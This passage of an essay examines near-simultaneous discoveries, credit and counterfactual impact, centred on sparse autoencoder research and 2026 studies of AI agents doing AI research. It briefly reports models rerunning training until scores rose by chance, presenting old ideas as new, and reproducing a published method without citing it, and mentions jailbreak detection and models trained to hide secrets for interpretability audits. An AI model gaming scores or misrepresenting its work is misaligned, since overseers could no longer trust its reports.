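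Short delays can add up along such a chain. If each of the three steps took 19 days longer, and no other work was holding up the next step, the project would finish 57 days later. But a paper that comes out 19 days earlier saves no time if the team that needs it won't read it until its current project ends.

A paper that came too late to speed up one result can also be on the longest chain to another. By December 2023, Marks and Mueller had built an early transcoder using the training method from Anthropic's October paper. Removing the Cunningham team's September paper would probably have delayed them by less than 19 days. Removing Anthropic's paper could have delayed them by much more, although it was the second to show that sparse autoencoders work.

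## What do near-ties mean for people choosing and funding research?

Near-ties in interpretability may be a reason to work on something else. If several teams are likely to reach a result within months of one another, anyone who joins them will probably bring it forward only a little, and might do more good on a problem that nobody else has taken up. The upstream reading instead supports work that many other teams can build on.

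### The case for going elsewhere

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for the first view in *Leading The Parade*. The title refers to the person who walks in front of a marching band. Wentworth thinks that if the leader turned down a side street, the band would hesitate and then continue along its route. He believes that most famous scientists were likewise slightly ahead of others in their field but had little effect on its direction.

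Wentworth's main example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately in the late 17th century. If either had never worked on it, the other would still have produced it. Wentworth argues that calculus would have arrived soon even without both men, because it would be surprising if two people had discovered it and nobody else was close.

His opposite example is information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematical account of how much information a message contains and how much a channel can carry. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier. Nobody else made much progress in between, and Shannon had no important new tool or data set. Wentworth concludes that the core ideas would probably have taken decades longer without him.

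Wentworth looks for two signs that a discovery was easy to replace. One is that someone else made it at the same time or earlier, and the other is that it came very soon after something it depended on. The second sign counts against transcoders, which several people tried within a few months of the paper that made them easy to build. It counts less against *Toy Models of Superposition*, because researchers could have trained its tiny networks many years earlier, although few had a reason to ask the question until language models became important.

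He would like someone to make a long list of discoveries, estimate whether each would otherwise have taken months, years or decades longer, and sort the list so that researchers could study the discoveries at the top. He does not know whether a speed-up of ten years is near the best anyone has achieved, because he has never seen a systematic study. When he tried using GPT-4 for this, it rated almost every discovery as easy to replace, usually with the same generic argument about multiple discovery.

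Wentworth's other candidates for the top of the list include penicillin, the germ theory of disease and special relativity. Such cases are hard to judge. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, for example, had published the central equations of special relativity by the time Albert Einstein's paper appeared in 1905, so it was a singleton only if the discovery was Einstein's interpretation of those equations.

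The discoveries that most clearly had no near-tie are those that went unnoticed for decades, but they may have had little impact. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and several botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The long gap suggests that nobody else was close to discovering them when he did. But genetics might have begun at about the same time if he had never published.

The reader who wrote in 2023 that no single team was critical applied similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders. Wentworth's essay has also influenced how some people choose projects. About two years after it appeared, one reviewer wrote that they thought of it whenever they considered joining a crowded field, and said the problem is real in AI safety.

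### Who else would have done the work?

Much of the disagreement is about how many people could have made a discovery. In the comments on *Leading the parade*, one reader doubts that more than about five people alive in Newton's time could have invented calculus. If two of them did, the other three might have been busy with something else. Another reader points out that the near-tie between Newton and Leibniz does not show whether the next person would have needed one more year or fifty.

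The reader who suggested the figure of five thinks that only Darwin and Wallace were close to natural selection, because nobody else published on it in the year and a half between their joint papers and *On the Origin of Species*. This is weak evidence, since a third discoverer could no longer present the idea as new once the joint papers were out.

The same reader thinks more people were working on ideas like Shannon's than Wentworth allows. Alan Turing, for example, had measured evidence in bans, where one ban multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by ten. Two independent pieces of evidence worth one ban each add up to two bans and multiply the odds by 100. Shannon measured information in a similar way, but another reader replied that the logarithmic scale was only a small part of Shannon's theory.

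People who are able to do something may also be unwilling to do it. A reader who leads parades at a renaissance fair reported that the parades go wherever the leader takes them, and that few people are willing to look silly in front of a crowd and also turn up on time. There was a similar shortage of people willing to pursue transcoders. Marks and Mueller had the idea and dropped it, and Chalnev tried it and got a discouraging result. Someone who counted everyone with the idea in early 2024 would have overestimated how many people were about to test it properly.

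The advice to leave crowded problems can also backfire, because everyone may leave. Suppose five researchers could solve a problem and each notices the other four. If each independently leaves with a probability of 50%, the chance that nobody stays is only 3% (0.5⁵). If the advice raises that probability to 90%, the chance becomes 59% (0.9⁵). The researchers can avoid this by telling one another what they plan to do, as Bussmann did when he saw Nabeshima's post on Matryoshka autoencoders.

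One commenter thought the advice would change little for researchers with realistic expectations, because anyone who wants recognition already has a reason to avoid a crowded race that only a few can win. Wentworth mostly agreed, but said his own aim was to learn what causes progress, which is harder to see in a history full of people who happened to finish first.

Another objection is that the first team can influence which of several similar technologies everyone adopts. Other additives could also make petrol burn more smoothly, so if somebody had popularised one of them before lead, much less lead would have entered people's bodies. Wentworth accepted that this could be a large source of impact, and asked for examples of people who had done it on purpose. Sparse autoencoders may be a small example, though probably not a deliberate one. The transcoders and improved encoders of 2024 all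 started from the same basic design, and a different method might have become the standard if its code had been available first.

### Dividing the credit

In a near-tie, removing either team changes little, so it can seem that nobody deserves credit for the result. One reader called splitting the credit for calculus equally between Newton and Leibniz the obvious but mediocre solution. The reader preferred a more complicated method, dividing the credit by the number of people who would have invented calculus within some period, which could still give both men a lot of credit because calculus was so valuable.

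Several commenters favoured the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. In the earlier example, team A finishes at month 12, team B at month 13, and the next team at month 24, so A and B together bring the result forward by 12 months.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 12 months | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 month | 11 months |
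| Average | 6.5 months | 5.5 months |

The two shares add up to the full 12 months, whereas removing each team separately accounts for only one.

The method can include upstream work too. Suppose A and B both needed an earlier paper to succeed, but the team at month 24 did not. Averaged over the six possible orders, the upstream paper gets about 7.8 months of credit, A gets 2.3 and B gets 1.8. If a second group had published the same upstream paper at the same time, each upstream group would get only about 2.9 months. Upstream work therefore gets more credit under the Shapley value only when it was hard to replace.

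The shares also depend on where we draw the line between teams. If we counted A and B as one team, the single upstream paper's share would fall from 7.8 months to 6, even though everyone had done the same work. This matters for sparse autoencoders because Sharkey led the December 2022 report and then supervised the Cunningham project, so we could count the two projects as the work of one team or two.

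A Shapley value is also a poor guide to choosing a project. If a third team joined A and B and also finished at month 13, its share would be about 3.7 months, even though it had not made the result arrive any sooner. A researcher seeking the largest share could end up in the kind of race that Wentworth warns against. The method is better suited to dividing a prize or judging a career after the work is done.

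We may want to reward good choices as well as results. One commenter imagined a researcher who tries hard to find a neglected problem, solves it, and then learns that someone else has solved it too. The researcher could not have known this, and withholding credit would discourage others from making the same sensible choice.

### Working upstream

If earlier shared work accounted for most of the impact in 2023, the best response to a crowded field may be for researchers to supply what the next teams will need, such as clear problem statements, tools or partial results.

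*Toy Models of Superposition* is the best example of a useful problem statement. Anthropic's researchers have since tried to state later problems as usefully. In the 2024 notes from Lindsey and colleagues, one researcher listed five further hurdles to understanding neural networks, described them as relatively unexplored, and said they did not necessarily have to be solved in order. If so, several teams can work on different hurdles without waiting for one another.

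Shared tools make it easier to join a line of research. Neel Nanda published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a replication of Anthropic's October 2023 paper, with "scrappy" training code, trained autoencoders and a browser-based tutorial. Chalnev adapted the training code for an early transcoder. The code probably saved each user only days or weeks, but the total saving could be large if many people used it.

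The December 2022 report is the clearest example of deliberate early release. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published a promising but incomplete result so that others could take it further, and several researchers soon replicated part of it. A reader replied that their own group had been doing similar work and had also found a clear signal in artificial data but not yet in real data. If that group would soon have published anyway, the report made less difference than the later papers' acknowledgements suggest.

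Anthropic was still publishing unfinished work in January 2025, including minor points that its researchers did not expect to turn into papers. Hoagy Cunningham and Adam Jermyn both co-wrote one note on training methods, so researchers from both of the 2023 papers were by then working together. A funder who still counted them as two independent groups would have overcounted.

Early release can draw more teams into a race and spread mistakes. The coding mistake behind the Conjecture team's plots, for example, went publicly uncorrected for six months. A premature negative result could do more damage by persuading people to abandon a method that works, as Chalnev's experiment might have done for transcoders. Releasing the code reduces the risk from both kinds of error, because readers can check whether a failure comes from the idea or from its settings.

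A team that learns it has been beaten to a result can still publish a short comparison with the other team's work. When two groups found similar features in a model trained on the board game Othello, one suggested that the other list where their methods and results differed. Such a list takes much less time to write than a paper, and it preserves a record that would otherwise be lost.

For funders, the number of existing teams matters more than whether there is a race. Each extra team shortens the expected wait for a result by less than the one before, so funding a second team can make sense when the result is valuable, but funding a tenth rarely does.

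Funders should not assume that every proposal has a rival. Clancy reports that in structural biology, only 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. Popular problems attract more teams than that average suggests, so a funder could ask applicants who else is working on the problem and what they would do if the project did not happen. A prize for solving a well-defined problem can itself create a race. The winner might then finish only a few months ahead, and much of the credit would belong to whoever defined the problem and paid for the prize.

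But good upstream work is hard to recognise in advance. In 2021, Yun and colleagues had a working method for finding features in a transformer, and few people followed it up. A funder who had backed their paper as shared groundwork would have been right about the method but waited a long time to see the benefit.

### Do AI systems count as the next team?

All these estimates of delay assume that the next team is human. If an AI system could produce the same result in a week, even a project with no human rivals might bring the result forward only slightly. Two experiments from 2026 tested this on AI research.

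*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match SDPO, a training method that researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, it usually gets a single score for each attempt, which does not show where the attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes with the feedback.

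Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and the figure was only 15% at similar running times. Fable's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups made old or ineffective ideas look new.

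The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so their results can't show whether they would have discovered the method independently. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning the source, but it still fell short of the original. The newer models' difficulties suggest that carrying out an idea was an obstacle, as well as thinking of one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less tightly defined task. They took the central questions from two papers that were not yet public, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents'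 papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering and started with hypotheses similar to the authors'. But they rejected those hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial data sets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

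The study covered only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents would succeed. The result resembles the early history of transcoders, when several people had the right idea but only one team tested it thoroughly enough to persuade others. An agent that can propose the obvious next step can't yet replace a team that carries it through. The study was itself part of a near-tie, since Kirgis and colleagues report that another group used a similar method at the same time to test AI research in the natural sciences.

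AI systems do better when a program can score each attempt. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes AI-optimised code for processing proteins that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers said it used much the same strategy as the best human solutions but executed it better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas for training a small image classifier quickly, whereas two earlier models had mostly adjusted the existing solution.

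METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven optimisation problems, and such successes had not yet changed the overall pace of improvement in them by August 2026. Language models had contributed to the records for two of the seven, but neither showed a clear change in its rate of improvement. Discovery had, however, sped up in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities.

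A researcher planning a new encoder for sparse autoencoders should probably still count AI agents among the competition, because an agent can try many variations and easily measure each one's reconstruction error and number of active features. For now, agents seem less likely to compete on decisions such as choosing superposition as the problem to solve, or giving transcoders another look after a poor first result. The experiments tested models that are no longer the newest, so this difference could shrink quickly.

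However, many runs of one model should not count as many teams. In the image-classifier test, every run of the two earlier models chose to shorten the same training schedule. If runs tend to produce the same ideas, they also tend to miss the same ones, so a thousand of them might add no more to a race than a few independent researchers.

AI systems could also help measure counterfactual impact directly. Researchers could give a model the work available before a discovery, with and without a particular earlier paper, and compare whether it makes the discovery. The model's training data would have to end before the discovery, and today's leading models were almost certainly trained on text about sparse autoencoders. The experiment would estimate how replaceable the paper was for that model, which may differ from how replaceable it was for people.

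## What did the second team add, and was the result worth having sooner?

Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder paper 19 days after the Cunningham team's September paper, so it did not bring the main finding any sooner, but it did change what other researchers could conclude. Cunningham and colleagues had worked mainly on the residual stream of models with several layers, so someone who had read only their paper could have doubted that the method worked on MLPs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, which on its own could have left readers wondering whether it would fail in deeper models.

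Anthropic's most useful addition may have been its control experiment with shuffled weights. The Cunningham team had compared its features with neurons and random directions in the same trained model, which could not show whether the features came from what the model had learned or from the text. In the shuffled network, Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of any features except those that responded to a single token. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

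### Replication, open tools and what they cost

The duplicated work took little compute, since each of the Cunningham team's training runs lasted less than an hour. The researchers' time mattered more. If five people had each spent half their time on the project for six months, for example, it would have taken 15 months of one researcher's work. Not all of this was wasted, because someone would have wanted to replicate the result anyway. Anthropic had already arranged to publish Neel Nanda's replication with its own paper.

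Duplication became a bigger problem in 2024, when several groups published competing improvements and nobody knew which was best. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. They found that autoencoders that scored better on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error for a given number of active features, were not reliably more useful. Matryoshka autoencoders scored slightly worse on the usual measures but did best on five of the eight. However, Chanin concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using two of the eight measures and that the others were noisier than people had assumed.

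The *SAEBench* project also shows how far the method had spread. Its two lead authors had no institutional affiliation, and most of the others worked outside the large laboratories. The team trained its autoencoders with dictionary_learning, an open-source library from Samuel Marks and his collaborators. A group at HSE University in Moscow and other institutes later used the same library and trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics card. EleutherAI, where much of the 2023 work was done, later developed new tests, including one in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that does not require a written description of each feature.

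Many of these outside groups used the open tools to look for faults in sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic alone had been able to train them, these tests might have come later. The second team helped by working on public models and sharing its code, although other people would probably have released similar tools within a few months.

### Where the researchers went

A second team's work also trains researchers. By August 2024, Hoagy Cunningham was at Anthropic, where he co-wrote a note on evaluating the interpretability of features. He also co-wrote the company's 2025 circuit tracing paper with colleagues including Trenton Bricken and Adam Jermyn from the October 2023 team. Aidan Ewart, Cunningham's co-author on the September paper, later worked with Marks on a set of test models with hidden behaviours.

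Anthropic gained an experienced researcher this way, but the field lost a source of independent evidence. Cunningham and Bricken provided separate evidence in 2023, whereas a result they co-author in 2025 counts as one group's finding.

By 2025, by contrast, Lee Sharkey, the researcher who did most to start the work on sparse autoencoders, was looking for something to replace them. He left Apollo Research, which he had co-founded, for the interpretability company Goodfire. In an interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), he discussed a method for finding mechanisms in a network's weights instead of features in its activations. In the same month, he argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the current wave of mechanistic interpretability had entered a crisis.

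### How much did the agreement prove?

Agreement between two teams is strong evidence only if they would not make the same mistake. Suppose we are 50% confident that sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses. If they do, a study will report success 80% of the time, and if they don't, it will still report success 20% of the time. One success raises our confidence to 80%. A second, fully independent success raises it to

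0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, or 94%.

But if both teams use the same flawed test and the second always gets the same answer as the first, our confidence stays at 80%.

The 2023 papers were only partly independent of each other. The teams wrote their own code and used different models, so a programming error or an oddity of one model is unlikely to explain both results. But both teams relied on the theory of superposition, used nearly the same loss function and the same automatic scoring method, and received comments on their drafts from some of the same people. If understandable features were poor evidence of how a model works, both teams would have been misled in the same way.

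Neither team had a reliable way to judge the quality of its results, and there was still no accepted standard for doing so when Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a much larger model in 2024. A researcher whose own team had worked on sparse autoencoders in 2023 wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design had hardly changed in eight months, apart from having more features per input dimension.

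The published record probably made the method look better than it was. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that few negative results had appeared by then. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers recalled that they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and that the method's advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough alternative to compare it with. A group that stopped after its first promising result would have added another apparent success to the literature.

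Researchers can also agree that a method finds understandable features even if it finds different ones each time. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and learned different sets of features, though their overall descriptions of the model's activations were nearly the same. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be more reliable for measuring properties of a whole layer than for establishing that a particular feature exists.

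### Tests with random networks

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol extended Anthropic's shuffled-weights control to much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token with new random numbers each time it appeared.

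A language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The control with random tokens scored close to chance. This suggests that a high score may require little more than a network that treats each word consistently, which even a random network does. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

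The features in the trained and random models differed, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. The experiment therefore shows that average scores are a poor test of sparse autoencoders, but not that the autoencoders find nothing.

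In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four of the newer autoencoder designs on the kind of artificial data that had started this line of work. They put 3,200 true features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used at most eight features per dimension, and the new ratio of 32 is closer to how people now use the method.

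When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the design that keeps the *k* largest coefficients recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, that design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. The early success on artificial data was real, but it depended on easier conditions than the method would later face.

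Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

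The mildest restriction required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This left considerable room for learning, since a direction at that limit is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. A good score under this rule means that the restriction barely affects the usual measures, although it ought to matter if autoencoders succeed by finding a model's true features. It does not mean that random directions work as well as learned ones.

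### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. The difficult examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in that text. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks.

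The simplest competitor was a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the model's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected a detector based on a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. But the linear probe was almost perfect even on the new examples. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

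The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set didn't. The team thinks it might have missed this with linear probes alone, although other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They doubted that the method or its relatives, including transcoders, would transform the field, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call the method useless. Nanda, a co-author who had worked on both methods, explained in the discussion that the decision rested on several failed applications, the method's many known flaws and its few convincing successes, rather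 than on this experiment alone.

Marks replied that the experiment was a poor test of autoencoders. Even a perfect one might not beat a linear probe, because the probe learns from labels for exactly the concept it has to detect. He thinks interpretability is most promising when no such labels exist. In one of his own experiments, a classifier that guessed professions from biographies had learned to rely on gender. People identified the autoencoder features related to gender and switched them off, without needing data that separated gender from profession.

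Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, which made the result less impressive, but he still thought the general argument held. He said anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason to be disappointed. He had never counted on one himself, because he expected even vague, approximate interpretability to be useful.

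### Can the tools predict what a model will do?

Marks later supervised one of the largest tests of these tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was given a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs had apparently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after CHIVE changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

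Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. After filtering out unclear cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma. An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

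Some agents could also use one of three tools up to five times per claim. A sparse autoencoder gave them descriptions of the features most active on the words they selected. An activation oracle, a model trained to interpret another model's activations, answered their questions. A natural-language autoencoder described activations in ordinary sentences. The table gives the probability that an agent ranked a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one; guessing would give 0.5.

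| Agent | Conversation only | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and changing the number of words or tool calls did not help. Anthropic uses similar tools to assess its own models before release, so the researchers had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

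The agents did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims.

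This may explain why the same kinds of tools had succeeded in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something and asked an investigator to find it. If a model has a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case nothing was out of place, and the agent had to work out which ordinary detail mattered.

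Another common defence is that the tools are good at suggesting explanations, which researchers can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may still have saved the original researchers time, but its suggestions were not very surprising.

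CHIVE leaves some important uses untested. Most of its behaviours were simple, and anyone with access to the model could find the answer by editing the prompt. The agents could read activations but not change them, so they couldn't use activation patching. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues say they still believe the tools can be valuable because no other method provides evidence about a model's internal states, but they advise treating any causal claim based on them as suggestive.

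Circuit tracing, which CHIVE did not test, might supply the missing connections because its graphs show how features influence one another. The full graphs can have millions of links, but Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes while losing only a fifth of the explanation. Their experiments on the original model broadly matched the graphs and are stronger evidence about causes than a list of active features. Circuit tracing is probably the best example of a success that grew out of the 2023 papers, but these experiments do not show that the graphs work better than simpler methods on a practical task.

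Researchers are also still working on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Anthropic published work by members of its fellowship programme on a new version, in which they called the method a valuable tool.

### Length times worth

These disagreements matter for counterfactual impact because the value of a speed-up depends on more than its length:

value of a speed-up = length × worth of having the result one month earlier.

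The Cunningham project may have brought the main claim forward by 79 days, or about 2.6 months. Suppose each month of earlier access saves other researchers 20 months of work if sparse autoencoders prove useful, and costs them 10 months of misdirected work if they don't. If the chance that they prove useful is 50%, the expected value is

2.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 13 months of work.

If the chance is 20%, the expected value is 2.6 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10), a loss of about 10 months. The project breaks even if the chance is one in three. A longer speed-up makes the gain or loss larger but cannot turn a loss into a gain, so a better estimate of the 79 days would not show whether the project did any good.

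This example shows a loss only if the earlier start meant more wasted work in total. If it also brought the critical tests of 2025 and 2026 forward by 79 days, the field would have spent just as long on a disappointing method and then moved on sooner. Public models and open code make earlier tests more likely, because they help critics as well as enthusiasts. The Bristol group, for example, ran its tests on the same family of models that the Cunningham team had used.

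How much people value getting the result 79 days sooner also depends on what they hoped to do with it. Someone who wanted a complete list of a model's features, as the 2022 paper on superposition had proposed, may now think the earlier start was worth little, but it can be worth much more to someone who wanted a rough tool for exploring data or a step towards circuit tracing. This disagreement matters even more for the 2022 paper, because its speed-up was probably longer than 79 days.
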